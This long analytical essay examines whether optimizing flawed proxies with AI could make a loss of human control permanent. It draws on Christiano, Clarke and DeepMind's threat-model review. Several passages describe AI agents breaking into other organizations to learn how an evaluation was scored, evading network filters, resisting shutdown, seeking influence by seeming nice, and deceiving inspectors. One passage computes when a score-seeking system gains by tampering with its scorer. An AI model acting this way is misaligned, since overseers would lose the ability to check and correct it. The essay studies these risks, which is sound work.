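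An independent measure would help, but acting on it makes it less independent. Suppose a government runs a survey that no developer trains on, and each year it drops the worst-scoring half of its policies and replaces them with variations on the rest. Keeping the top half applies log 2 (about 0.7) nats of selection for good survey results. Ten years of this could apply up to 6.9 nats, as much as keeping only the top thousandth of policies. If the survey tracks welfare closely, the selection may still do good. If it has a blind spot, the government has spent ten years selecting for policies that exploit it, even though every official was trying to correct the original proxies.

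### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems show how optimizing a fixed proxy can fail, also prove that updating the proxy can prevent this failure. Their method relies on each feature's sensitivity, which is how much true utility increases when the feature gets slightly more resources. As Neth explains, the person keeps changing the proxy so that it covers the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while every other feature stays constant. The robot then moves resources from the features where they add the least utility to those where they add the most. If Compactness holds, the world converges to the best feasible state.

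We can see this by adding a third feature, health, to Neth's world of happiness and beauty. True utility is the sum of the three levels, a level of x still uses 2^x units of resources, and the budget is 26 units. At the start, extra resources would do the most good in health and the least in happiness, so the first proxy is the sum of health and happiness.

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Health | True utility |
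|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| After optimizing happiness + health | 3.17 | 3 | 3.17 | 9.340 |
| After optimizing happiness + beauty | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 9.345 |
| Best feasible state | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 9.346 |

Two incomplete proxies bring the world very close to the best state, but only because beauty stays fixed in the first stage. If the robot could also change beauty, it would cut beauty to its floor of 0 and raise happiness and health to 3.64 each. True utility would then be 7.29, lower than at the start.

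Neth objects that the method requires the measurements that people use proxies to avoid. People must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may eventually have to enter the proxy. They must know each feature's sensitivity in each state, which requires measuring true utility. They must also hold the omitted features constant, which is hard if they cannot measure them. Using several proxies at once, as some machine learning developers do, makes failure less likely, but all the proxies may omit the same unmeasured feature.

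### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a less demanding rule he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, optimize it, and stop if true utility starts to fall. Then they look for a better proxy and start again. They don't need to measure true utility, only to know whether it is rising or falling. The rule only keeps people from continuing once they are doing harm. It does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because true utility might fall immediately.

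Neth finds the rule plausible for public policy, but he notes that it can be hard to tell whether things are getting worse, particularly when the effects of optimization are delayed. Suppose, for example, that true utility after t years of optimization is 10t − t², which peaks at 25 after five years. If people learn of the decline L years late, they lose L² points before they stop. They lose 1 point if they learn a year late, and all 25 if they learn five years late, which leaves them where they started. If AI makes everything happen s times as fast, the loss from the same delay is (sL)², so doubling the speed quadruples the loss.

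People also have to work out why things are getting worse. Neth points out that a proxy may be doing good while a natural disaster or a hostile group does greater harm, in which case it would be a mistake to stop optimizing it. People could also make the opposite mistake and keep optimizing a proxy that is causing the harm. If a city's health declines while its AI-run clinics report excellent results, officials may blame the food supply and expand the clinics.

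Finally, people must be able to stop optimizing the proxy. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep using a failing proxy, and an AI system might resist being switched off, though a system that did so to protect its own aims would then be adversarial. Neth thinks it is arguably easier to make sure that AI systems let people switch them off than to design an ideal proxy for every situation.

### Corrections in 2026

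AI companies corrected several failures in 2026, which gives some evidence about how well people apply such rules in practice. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In February, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In July, after another audit, it withdrew its recommendation of a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

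Neth treats this kind of change as updating an imperfect proxy, and thinks people who move the goalposts for AI are often right to do so. The two audits show that a company will give up a popular measure when it finds the measure defective. However, flaws in a coding benchmark are easier to detect than flaws in crime statistics. A programmer can write a correct solution and see the test reject it, but nobody can quickly check whether a country's crime statistics still track safety. A company can also drop a benchmark without giving up a product, whereas a police force that abandons its main target may have to reorganize its work.

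The pauses in training are stronger evidence, because they delayed the companies in a competitive race. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They may therefore have started out pursuing a score, although a break-in at another company is hard to call non-adversarial. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

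Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

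A critic of the non-correction premise can fairly point to these decisions, since competition did not stop either company from pausing. But the companies were not always quick to recognize what had happened, even though these failures had identifiable victims and computer logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. Anthropic's disclosure came on July 30, although the evaluations involved dated back to April. OpenAI's first pause also did not prevent the September incident, so stopping for a few weeks did not fix the underlying problem.

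### Why slow failures are harder to notice

A gradual decline is harder to notice than a sudden event such as a break-in, because ordinary variation can mask it. Suppose an unmanipulated yearly index of how well public institutions work falls by half a point a year, with random variation of about 3 points up or down. It would take about 12 years of data for the trend to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a trend seriously. By then the index would have fallen 6 points, a drop that would stand out immediately if it happened in a single year. If the decline were twice as fast, people would detect it after about 8 years, but the index would have fallen 8 points by then.

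This calculation assumes that the index stays accurate and that somebody created it before the decline began. The software company that doubled its code changes had records showing that human review was declining. Few institutions keep a comparable record of whether their officials still understand the decisions they approve.

Slow failures also lack an obvious person to complain. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and had strong reason to report it. When many firms each leave the public slightly worse informed, nobody has such clear knowledge of the harm or as strong a reason to report it, and many people will be better off in the meantime.

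Fixing visible failures quickly could even make slow ones harder to correct. Christiano warns in *What failure looks like* that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". He was writing about influence-seeking systems, but the same could happen with proxies. Governments tend to act on scandals, so if companies fix every scandal within weeks, governments may have little reason to pay for the surveys, audits and human expertise that could reveal a decline over decades.

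## What could make the drift permanent

A government that neglects its surveys and audits may still discover what went wrong, even if that takes fifty or a hundred years. The permanence premise is that by then nobody could fix it. This is harder to support than the claim that repair would be slow, because humanity could have a very long time to succeed.

### Lasting harm and irreversible harm

Ord considers a state of affairs locked in if people cannot reverse it even if most of them want to. In an interview that *What is lock-in* cites, Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, instead counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Writing may pass Finnveden's test, since people will probably still write in 10,000 years, but they could give it up if they wanted to. The permanence premise requires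 harm that lasts because people cannot end it.

The loss of control can become permanent only if the obstacle to repair keeps growing or a single event does damage that nobody can undo. An obstacle that stays the same size only delays repair, however large it is, unless it makes repair impossible from the start. Suppose people have a 10% chance each century of regaining control of their institutions. The chance that they fail for 1,000 years is about 35%, but the chance that they fail for 10,000 years is only about 1 in 38,000. If the chance of success instead starts at 10% and halves each century, because each generation finds the task harder than the last, the chance that nobody ever succeeds is about 81%.

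### Five mechanisms and an objection to each

Clarke proposes five mechanisms that could lock in the world described in Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay: short-term incentives, regulatory capture, genuine ambiguity, dependency and opposition. Clarke uses the first three to explain why people would rely more and more on AI systems even though some people could see that it was a mistake, and the last two to explain why the result would be permanent.

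A commenter on an online overview of five AI threat models objects that none of them would lead to existential catastrophe without AI systems that seek power. The commenter argues that a society too dependent on AI to give it up might still be able to improve it. Banning social media would be very hard, for example, but changing how it works has been easier. YouTube's recommendation system first maximized clicks, and YouTube later modified it to learn from human feedback. If people can keep making such improvements, permanent dependence on AI need not harm them.

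Short-term incentives cause trouble when each organization gains by using AI systems with bad targets, even though all would be better off if none did. Clarke's example is predictive policing software that is biased against people of colour. A department with a crime target and a small budget does better with cheap software than with staff who work on fairness, and a chief who abandoned the software might damage their career. The commenter sees no reason why such problems would be much harder to solve in several hundred years than now.

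The best reply is that a delay in repairing the drift may be enough to make it permanent if people could take an irreversible step in the meantime. Suppose that each year they have a 5% chance of agreeing on a repair and a 1% chance of taking such a step. The irreversible step comes first with a probability of about 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. If competition cuts the yearly chance of agreement to 1%, that probability rises to 50%. But competition alone doesn't supply the irreversible step, so the reply depends on some other mechanism that does.

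Under regulatory capture, people who profit from the current targets also pay to keep them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to restrict it. The commenter replies that if the danger is companies that act on bad values forever, the problem lies with the developers, and making AI systems do what their operators intend would not solve it. That is a fair criticism of an argument for alignment research, but it has less force against the claim that proxies alone could cause a catastrophe, because that claim allows human greed to contribute as long as no AI system seeks influence. Capture still seems too weak to last forever, since executives die, companies fail and political coalitions break up. To become permanent, it would need something that kept a company's objectives in force after everyone who chose them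 had gone.

Genuine ambiguity means informed people cannot agree whether anything is wrong. Clarke notes that defenders of the system would have the better evidence, since every clear measure would be improving, while critics could point only to a vague sense that life should be better. AI-generated misinformation could make the problem worse without convincing anyone of a falsehood, if it divided people's attention enough to stop them acting together. The commenter replies, as with incentives, that people already face this difficulty and it need not grow.

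The ambiguity might grow, however, as people lose their basis for comparison. Someone who remembers a police force that investigated burglaries can tell that the present one does not. Their grandchildren would have to rely on records, and if AI systems had written those records to score well, each generation would know less about what it had lost. But old books, films and court files would survive unless someone destroyed them, so the ambiguity could deepen but would not necessarily become complete.

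Dependency is a more plausible way for the drift to become permanent. Clarke asks what would happen if research suggested that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would probably modify the grid and try to refute the research, because giving up electricity would destabilize society and could make war more likely. AI could create a deeper dependency because people would also lose the skills to replace it. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, countries would save money by closing medical and law schools. In the comments, Clarke adds that an institution made up of AI systems would not need the junior posts in which people learn the work, because it could copy an experienced system.

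The YouTube example counts against this mechanism only if people remain able to find and fix faults, and deskilling could take that ability away. YouTube's engineers understood the system and had a commercial reason to improve it. A health ministry that had employed no doctors for two generations might not know what to change. People could still relearn the skills, for example by reopening a medical school and having AI systems that were not resisting them teach there. Shah expects modularity to remain a key principle in organizing AI systems, which would help if it let people take back one function at a time. But he also thinks that by the time AI systems replace whole institutions, it will probably be far too late to do anything about the future.

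AI systems could make the drift permanent by opposing attempts to repair it. The commenter replies that this assumes power-seeking, which is plainly correct for one form of opposition. Clarke imagines general AI systems that defend their scores by dividing the movement against them, undermining its leaders and cutting funds for research into better objectives. Those actions go well beyond running a police force or a hospital.

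Clarke also describes a quieter form, in which the systems do so well by the official measures that people never form a movement. Some of this would come from manipulation. Clarke cites Stuart Russell's claim that recommendation algorithms make users' views more extreme because people with extreme views are more predictable, which makes it easier to show them things they will click on. An algorithm could do this because it raised clicks, without having any aim regarding its own future. The commenter's answer is therefore incomplete for this form, since people whose values had shifted might not want to repair anything. But the obstacle is again mostly human ignorance or indifference, and the defender has to explain why it would keep growing.

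### A pledge to pause

Competition recently weakened one safeguard, Anthropic's pledge to pause. The company first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, that this implied Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

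Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

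Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will wait until it matches them. Anthropic makes no promise to wait in a close race against a careless rival, where competitive pressure is strongest.

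Anthropic also found that uncertainty about the biological risk from its models left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Its 2026 announcement reports that the models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not establish that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive.

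Anthropic's old pledge was less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the original policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also note that the 2026 change left existing protections in place, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. At first they were particularly concerned that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitment without the new public reporting that came with it.

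Nine months later, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a pause anyway. It had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, although no safety incident had forced it to. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

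This supports the commenter's view of short-term incentives. Competition led a company to withdraw a promise, but the company later did a modest version of what it had promised. The delay was still short compared with the time a society might need to rebuild its institutions. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, relays the company's argument that six weeks is substantial when the leading US developers are often only a few months apart, a gap that a two-year delay would far exceed.

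Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom". He thinks a careful company can counteract it by example, but he also wants legislation. He proposes that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own.

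### Three precedents

Clarke looks for the five mechanisms in history and finds three cases. Together, they make lock-in seem more plausible to Clarke, but they are "far from decisive evidence". The cases differ in whether anyone with their own aims obstructed repair.

| Precedent | Mechanisms | Opponent with its own aims | What proved hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Incentives, capture, ambiguity | Companies that lobby against climate laws | Physical changes to the climate |
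| Agricultural revolution | Incentives, dependency | Rival farming communities, but nobody had to defend farming itself | Dependence on farming |
| Colonization of New Zealand | Incentives, ambiguity, opposition | The British | Māori loss of land and power |

During efforts to limit climate change, a power company that gave up fossil fuels on its own risked losing business to those that did not. Clarke reports that five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 lobbying the European Union to weaken its climate laws. These opponents were human, so they fit a scenario without influence-seeking AI, but they only slowed the response. The damage is irreversible because of how the climate works, so this precedent shows how delay can combine with an irreversible process.

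The agricultural revolution needed less opposition to become permanent. Farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years by bringing epidemics, harder labour and a poorer diet, although researchers dispute some of the evidence from skeletons. Communities adopted it because farmers could raise larger populations and drive out foragers. After some generations they could not go back, because foraging would not have fed so many people and they had forgotten many of the skills.

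Yet people later became far healthier without giving up farming, by breeding better crops, cleaning their water and learning to treat disease. Much of the harm ended even though the technology stayed, and the commenter draws the same distinction about AI. The precedent supports a claim that bad effects could last for millennia, which would be appalling, but it does not support the permanence premise.

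New Zealand is the closest match, and Shah found it surprisingly apt. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns and tools, because tribes without guns suffered devastating losses to those that had them. The land sold for very low prices. In 1848, for example, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. At first, trade made the Māori better off.

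Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it under an 1863 law and fought wars to keep control. By then, the Māori had already lost a great deal through incentives and ambiguity, but the buyers had wanted the land for their own purposes from the start. New Zealand's history shows how a people can gradually lose control of their future while each step looks reasonable, but it offers little support for the idea that this could happen without an opponent.

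### Permanence without an opponent

Humans could keep losing bargaining power in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe even if nobody was trying to cause it. Each generation would have less to withhold than the one before, so this loss could be the growing obstacle that the commenter thinks Clarke's first and third mechanisms lack.

But leverage matters only when someone refuses a request. If AI systems seek no influence, they will obey whoever has the authority to change their targets. If those people refuse to change them, a few humans are keeping control from the rest, but humanity as a whole has not lost it. For everyone to lose control without an opponent, the people in charge must be unable to work out what to order or to bear the consequences of ordering it. An obedient system could help with both problems by explaining itself or by handing over its work gradually. Declining leverage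 is therefore a better explanation of a very long delay than of a permanent one.

Physical damage can make the drift permanent by itself. In Critch's production web scenario, machines use up the oxygen and drinking water that people need, and the resulting extinction is irreversible. Hobson argues in a comment on Clarke's post that human survival is a very specific state of the world, which would continue only if some system were optimizing for it. He thinks powerful systems with other targets could therefore wipe people out as a side effect, though he allows that decades of the quieter decline Clarke describes might come first.

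Physical ruin is easier to notice than a loss of understanding. People whose water is running out can tell without a survey, and they have strong reasons to act. Clarke argues that faster damage is more likely to alarm people into acting together, but leaves them less time to do it. Physical damage would therefore lead to catastrophe only if it became irreversible before it became obvious, or if society had already lost the ability to respond.

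Fixed objectives could more directly make a temporary mistake last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to build institutions that competently pursued them, for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. Digital systems can store exact copies of their goals in many places and use error correction to repair any that change. An institution could also preserve the AI systems that first interpreted its goals and consult them about unclear new cases. It would have to be powerful enough to survive its rivals, which it might be if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

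Their argument concerns feasibility, so it doesn't establish that anyone would do this with a flawed proxy. People might do so to solve the problem of competition. Suppose rival states agree to limit their automated armies and economies, but neither trusts the other to keep its word. They could have an AI system enforce the agreement and forbid it to accept amendments, so that neither side could cheat by changing the terms. The agreement would need measurable limits, such as reported computing power or weapons counts. If those measures later stopped matching what both sides wanted, the system would keep enforcing them.

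That system would resist repair because people had told it to. It would not be seeking influence in the usual sense, since keeping its powers would be part of its assigned task. It would still oppose anyone who tried to change the rules, even if it were classed as non-adversarial. The example also assumes that the designers left out an amendment procedure, which most constitutions and many treaties include. This kind of permanence would come more from a single deliberate choice made under pressure than from gradual drift.

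Early space settlement could make such a choice harder to undo. If companies or states could claim whatever they reached first, they might send self-copying probes designed to settle as much territory as possible, before anyone had agreed what the settlements were for. A probe that left ten years ago at 90% of the speed of light would now be nine light-years away. A second probe launched now at 95% of the speed of light would take 180 years to catch it, and by then the first might have settled several star systems.

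However, a radio message would reach the first probe in 90 years. People could still correct a bad target, though slowly, as long as the designers had built the probes to accept new instructions. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry settlers beyond the reach of any message, but only in very remote galaxies.

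## Whether the story needs AI systems that seek influence

Some researchers think optimizing flawed proxies would be catastrophic only if AI systems resisted correction for reasons of their own. For example, people could still correct a space probe that accepts new instructions, but not one that rejects them because it wants to keep its territory. Other researchers think flawed targets and market competition could cause a catastrophe even if no system had such an aim. The two cases may not be separate, because a system that pursues its score hard enough may start to seek influence.

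### Power-seeking as the source of permanence

Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay is often called "you get what you measure". Mau, the commenter who objected to each of Clarke's five lock-in mechanisms, argues in *All of Mau's Comments + Replies* that this scenario threatens humanity's survival or potential only as a form of power-seeking AI. Mau reasons that people can repair a bad target as long as nothing stops them, and expects only one obstacle on Clarke's list, power-seeking AI, to last.

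One person replying to Mau agrees, calling misaligned power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in". This person thinks flawed measures could also make it harder to use AI on problems that lack quick feedback, such as improving governance, but sees this as a missed opportunity, in the same category as failures of the education system, and not as an existential risk.

The argument by elimination depends on a complete list, but Clarke's five mechanisms leave out physical ruin and an enforcement system designed to reject amendments. Either could be permanent even if no AI system sought power. The comparison with education also seems too mild for the world Christiano describes. A country can recover from bad schools because its courts, newspapers and elections still work, whereas in Christiano's story they all deteriorate together. These exceptions are narrow, though, and outside them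 a defender of the proxy story still has to meet Mau's challenge by naming an obstacle that keeps growing.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that you "should only be concerned about your AI killing everyone because of inner alignment", that is, because training gave it the wrong aims. He did not think that writing an objective that rules out killing was the hard part, and he thought that researchers who disagree become optimistic about totally inadequate solutions.

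This comment takes deliberate killing out of the proxy story but leaves the loss of control. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording led readers, including a writer at Vox, to imagine a future without robot armies. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important in Part II, and he expected a robot takeover soon after the world of Part I, perhaps about a year later. But he blamed the earlier loss of control, which happened before any robot army existed. If he is right about the timing, the takeover would come too soon for anyone to learn whether people could have recovered from the proxies. Anyone who claims that proxies alone could cause existential catastrophe therefore has to argue that people would have stayed powerless even without a takeover.

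### Part II of the 2019 essay

Part II explains where influence-seeking systems would come from. Some patterns tend to expand their own influence. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. These patterns can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds them back.

Machine learning searches through a vast number of policies, which determine what a system does given what it observes, and keeps those that score well. Suppose one policy aims to help customers and another aims to gain influence. The influence-seeking policy has reason to help customers too, because companies deploy and trust systems that score well. The training score therefore can't be used to tell the two policies apart.

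Christiano doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intended, so influence-seekers may be more common among possible policies. But training modifies successful policies gradually, and it may find one that roughly does the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to perform well in training as a means of gaining influence.

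That protection could disappear as systems become more capable. If a system has learned its intended goal slightly inaccurately, training could improve its score either by correcting the error or by making it seek influence a little more. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

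These systems would be difficult to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seekers to immune systems, and says these attempts work only while the suppressor understands more than the influence-seeker. In a later talk, he gave reasons to doubt that people would keep this advantage. AI systems may have seen far more data about their field than any human, think very quickly and be very numerous. People would then have to automate the suppression as well, and selection could favour influence-seekers among the systems that did it.

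At first, influence-seekers make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. The greater danger begins once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. During a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, a few systems behave unexpectedly, which creates unfamiliar conditions for others, and the failures spread. Influence-seekers then stop cooperating because their aim has shifted to controlling what comes after the collapse. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and their automated forces ignore it.

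Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether influence-seekers would want a collapse. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose, so they should police one another. He pointed out that world leaders could all launch coups at the same time, but that this doesn't make it likely that they will. Wei Dai replied that AI systems might expect people to take back their influence if they didn't act, or might see a chance to seize human property. He also gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves without especially strong coordination. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company does now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

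In Part II, powerful AI systems would oppose repair after the collapse. This growing obstacle to recovery, which Part I lacks, supports the premise that the catastrophe would be permanent. But Part II depends on the uncertain claim that training would produce AI systems that seek influence, and the resulting catastrophe would not come from proxy optimization alone.

### Deception that training rewards

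In 2022, DeepMind's AGI safety team sorted published accounts of existential risk from misaligned AI by their technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The team used two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Specification gaming, as the team defined it, requires training feedback that rewards something a competent and well-motivated system would not do. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations outside its training data.

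The scheme has two paths: misaligned power-seeking and the interaction of multiple systems. In the second, the danger comes from complicated relations between systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop or replace.

Part I of Christiano's essay best fits the category in which specification gaming leads to catastrophe through interacting systems. Five of the accounts the team reviewed, along with its own consensus view, instead combined specification gaming and goal misgeneralization with power-seeking. The team found no account in which goal misgeneralization led to catastrophe through interacting systems, but it had not analysed that path much. The absence of such accounts may therefore reflect where researchers have looked, and is weak evidence about what would happen.

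John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that the story did not need a scheming system. Training on people's approval already rewards misleading answers that people like, even if the system has no plan to mislead anyone, as with the assistant trained on customers' ratings. He thought Christiano's Part I deserved more probability because it needed fewer assumptions, though he did not reject the scheming story and expected advanced systems to plan towards goals.

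The comparison depends on what the simpler story includes. Let C be an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and let D mean that explicit deception by an AI system was involved. Then

P(C) = P(C and D) + P(C and not D).

A story that leaves out the detail about deception is at least as probable as one that includes it, because P(C) can't be smaller than P(C and D). But a story that rules out explicit deception also adds an assumption, and the formula doesn't make that story more likely than one with explicit deception.

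One of the DeepMind researchers, speaking personally in reply to Wentworth, guessed that the odds were about 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception. On that guess, about 5% of such catastrophes would happen without it.

The researcher's main reason was that humans can constrain AI systems, for example by switching off a data centre. A system with an undesirable goal that never thought about deceiving people would openly ask them to help with that goal, and they would stop it. To succeed without thinking about people at all, a system would need to be free of such constraints and powerful enough to wipe out humanity. The researcher expected systems to become capable of deliberate deception well before that point. Even an unconstrained system would probably have to consider whether people might build a rival.

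This is a good argument about a system whose plan would alarm anyone who heard it, but it is weaker against a series of harmful steps that people accept. When the police system in the earlier example openly proposes a longer complaint form, people may well help introduce it, despite the harm, because the numbers look good.

The odds also concern explicit deception, which differs from influence-seeking. A chatbot might give a false compliment because it has worked out that this will earn a better rating, without wanting influence over anybody. A purchasing system might seek influence openly, by buying suppliers that its owner never asked it to control. The probability of a catastrophe from proxies alone could therefore be higher or lower than the researcher's guess implies.

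Wentworth and the researcher then discussed what deception would look like inside a system, which Wentworth compared to human self-deception. People often reinterpret their own actions in a flattering way and then sincerely present that version to others. They also behave better, without planning to, when someone is watching. He expected training on approval to produce similar habits, which inspectors could miss if they looked only for thoughts about deceiving people.

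The researcher thought inspectors might still detect the deception, because the system would at some point compute some form of reason for preferring the deceptive action, and people might be able to extract that knowledge. Wentworth replied that intelligent systems often save effort by never considering worse options, so a system might compute nothing about the honest answer. Both accepted that this disagreement was not central, but it matters for the non-correction premise because a deceptive habit that leaves no trace in the system's computation would be harder to catch than a plan to lie.

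### Selection for influence without intent

Another commenter asked Wentworth whether deception would be enough for an existential catastrophe, since a language model that deceived everyone it talked to would do some harm but would not lead them towards any particular end. Wentworth answered that companies would give AI systems control of large parts of the economy because this was profitable. Systems that misled people in ways that gained power, intentionally or not, would tend to earn more, so companies would use more of them.

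A reply under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* describes a similar process for goals, in which people and organizations that pursue what is easy to measure tend to outcompete those whose goals are harder to measure. AI could make this worse even if competition became no fiercer.

In a comment on Christiano's essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed to algorithms that already gain influence in this way. Once an algorithm has some influence, people care about it and put more into it, which increases its influence. For example, a shop that depends on a search engine will rewrite its pages to suit the ranking. This makes the search engine more important to the shop, even though the ranking program does not seek influence.

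Suppose 1% of hospitals use a version of some scheduling software that stores records in a format no competing product can read. Hospitals find this version hard to leave, so the ratio of its users to everyone else grows by 20% a year. After t years, the ratio is

(1/99) × 1.2^t,

which reaches 1 after about 25 years. At that point half of all hospitals use it. If the software's makers tested versions every three months and kept the ones with the best retention, and the ratio grew by 20% each time, this would take a little over six years. No version of the software has to know that it is making hospitals dependent.

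The software seeks influence only in a loose sense, since it gains control beyond its assigned task without aiming to. One way to test for such an aim is to change what the market rewards. If a regulator required readable records, the closed format would lose its advantage and hospitals could switch. A system that aimed to keep the hospitals would then look for another way to do so, such as making record transfers fail. The scheduling software would not, so by this test it is non-adversarial.

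The same test reveals a weakness in the argument that selection could replace influence-seeking. Selection can reverse as soon as people change the criteria, and systems without aims of their own will not resist. The harm would become permanent only if something prevented people from changing the criteria.

Profits could do part of this. The firms that gain most from closed formats would have the most money to lobby against open ones, and each year of success would leave them with more. Their AI systems could write the lobbying material as an assigned task. This obstacle would grow over time, so it is a better answer to Mau than any of the five mechanisms alone. But the firms would still have owners and managers, some of whom need working hospitals. As with declining leverage, all of humanity would lose control only if these people could no longer tell what to change or could not afford to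 change it.

### From seeking a score to seeking influence

Proxy optimization and influence-seeking, which the argument has so far treated as separate, may not stay separate if a system comes to care about its score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote in 2026 about "fitness-seeking", in which a system is motivated to do well on the criteria that determine which behaviour is favoured in training and deployment. The system might, for example, care only about getting a high reward for the present task, or it might also care about later training or whether the company keeps using it.

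A system with the narrow motive has little reason to influence who governs a country next year. It might still interfere with whatever produces its score today, and METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack are consistent with this motive. Someone who saw only the result of the interference could easily mistake it for a bid for power. The broader motives would make an actual bid more likely.

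The step from pursuing a score to controlling it can be small. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns a system 0.8 on average. Tampering with the scorer earns 1 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does, and p is the chance that nobody notices. A system that cares only about its expected score will tamper when

p > 0.8.

The system behaves well if p, the chance that tampering escapes notice, is 0.6 and tampers if p is 0.9, although its motive is the same in both cases. Harder tasks lower the threshold. If honest work on some policy problem scores only 0.3, tampering scores higher on average whenever p is above 0.3. This is a problem in Christiano's story because the hardest tasks for an AI system are often also the hardest for people to check, so p is often high where the threshold is low.

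A commenter in the DeepMind discussion argued more generally that a reward based only on what someone can observe also rewards any action that makes bad results look good. Another participant agreed but thought it far too demanding to require a reward that works in all possible situations, since developers only need one that a given system can't fool. Whether a reward is safe therefore depends on the system's abilities, and one that is safe for this year's model may not be safe for the next.

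None of this proves that strong optimization must produce influence-seeking. Training on a score can produce a system that performs the rewarded behaviour without caring about the score. Even a system that does care about its score will follow a new scorer if it can't stop people from installing one. It threatens human control when it can stop them and has a reason to care about the change.

If strong optimization usually creates influence-seeking systems, proxies alone could cause a catastrophe only when the pressure is strong enough to ruin something vital but too weak to create such systems. A catastrophe under stronger pressure would involve an influence-seeking system, so proxy optimization would not have caused it *alone*. Proxy optimization could still reasonably be called the root cause, since nobody added a desire for influence, and that gives developers a reason to worry about bad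 proxies.

### The premises without influence-seeking

We can test these views by imagining that developers prevent AI systems from ever seeking influence, but companies and governments keep using flawed proxies. The table shows how this would affect each premise.

| Premise | If only power-seeking makes harm permanent | If market selection is enough | If strong pressure produces influence-seeking |
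|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Pressure | Stands | Stands | Stands only below the level that produces influence-seeking |
| Delegation | Stands | Stands | Stands, if weaker systems are still worth using |
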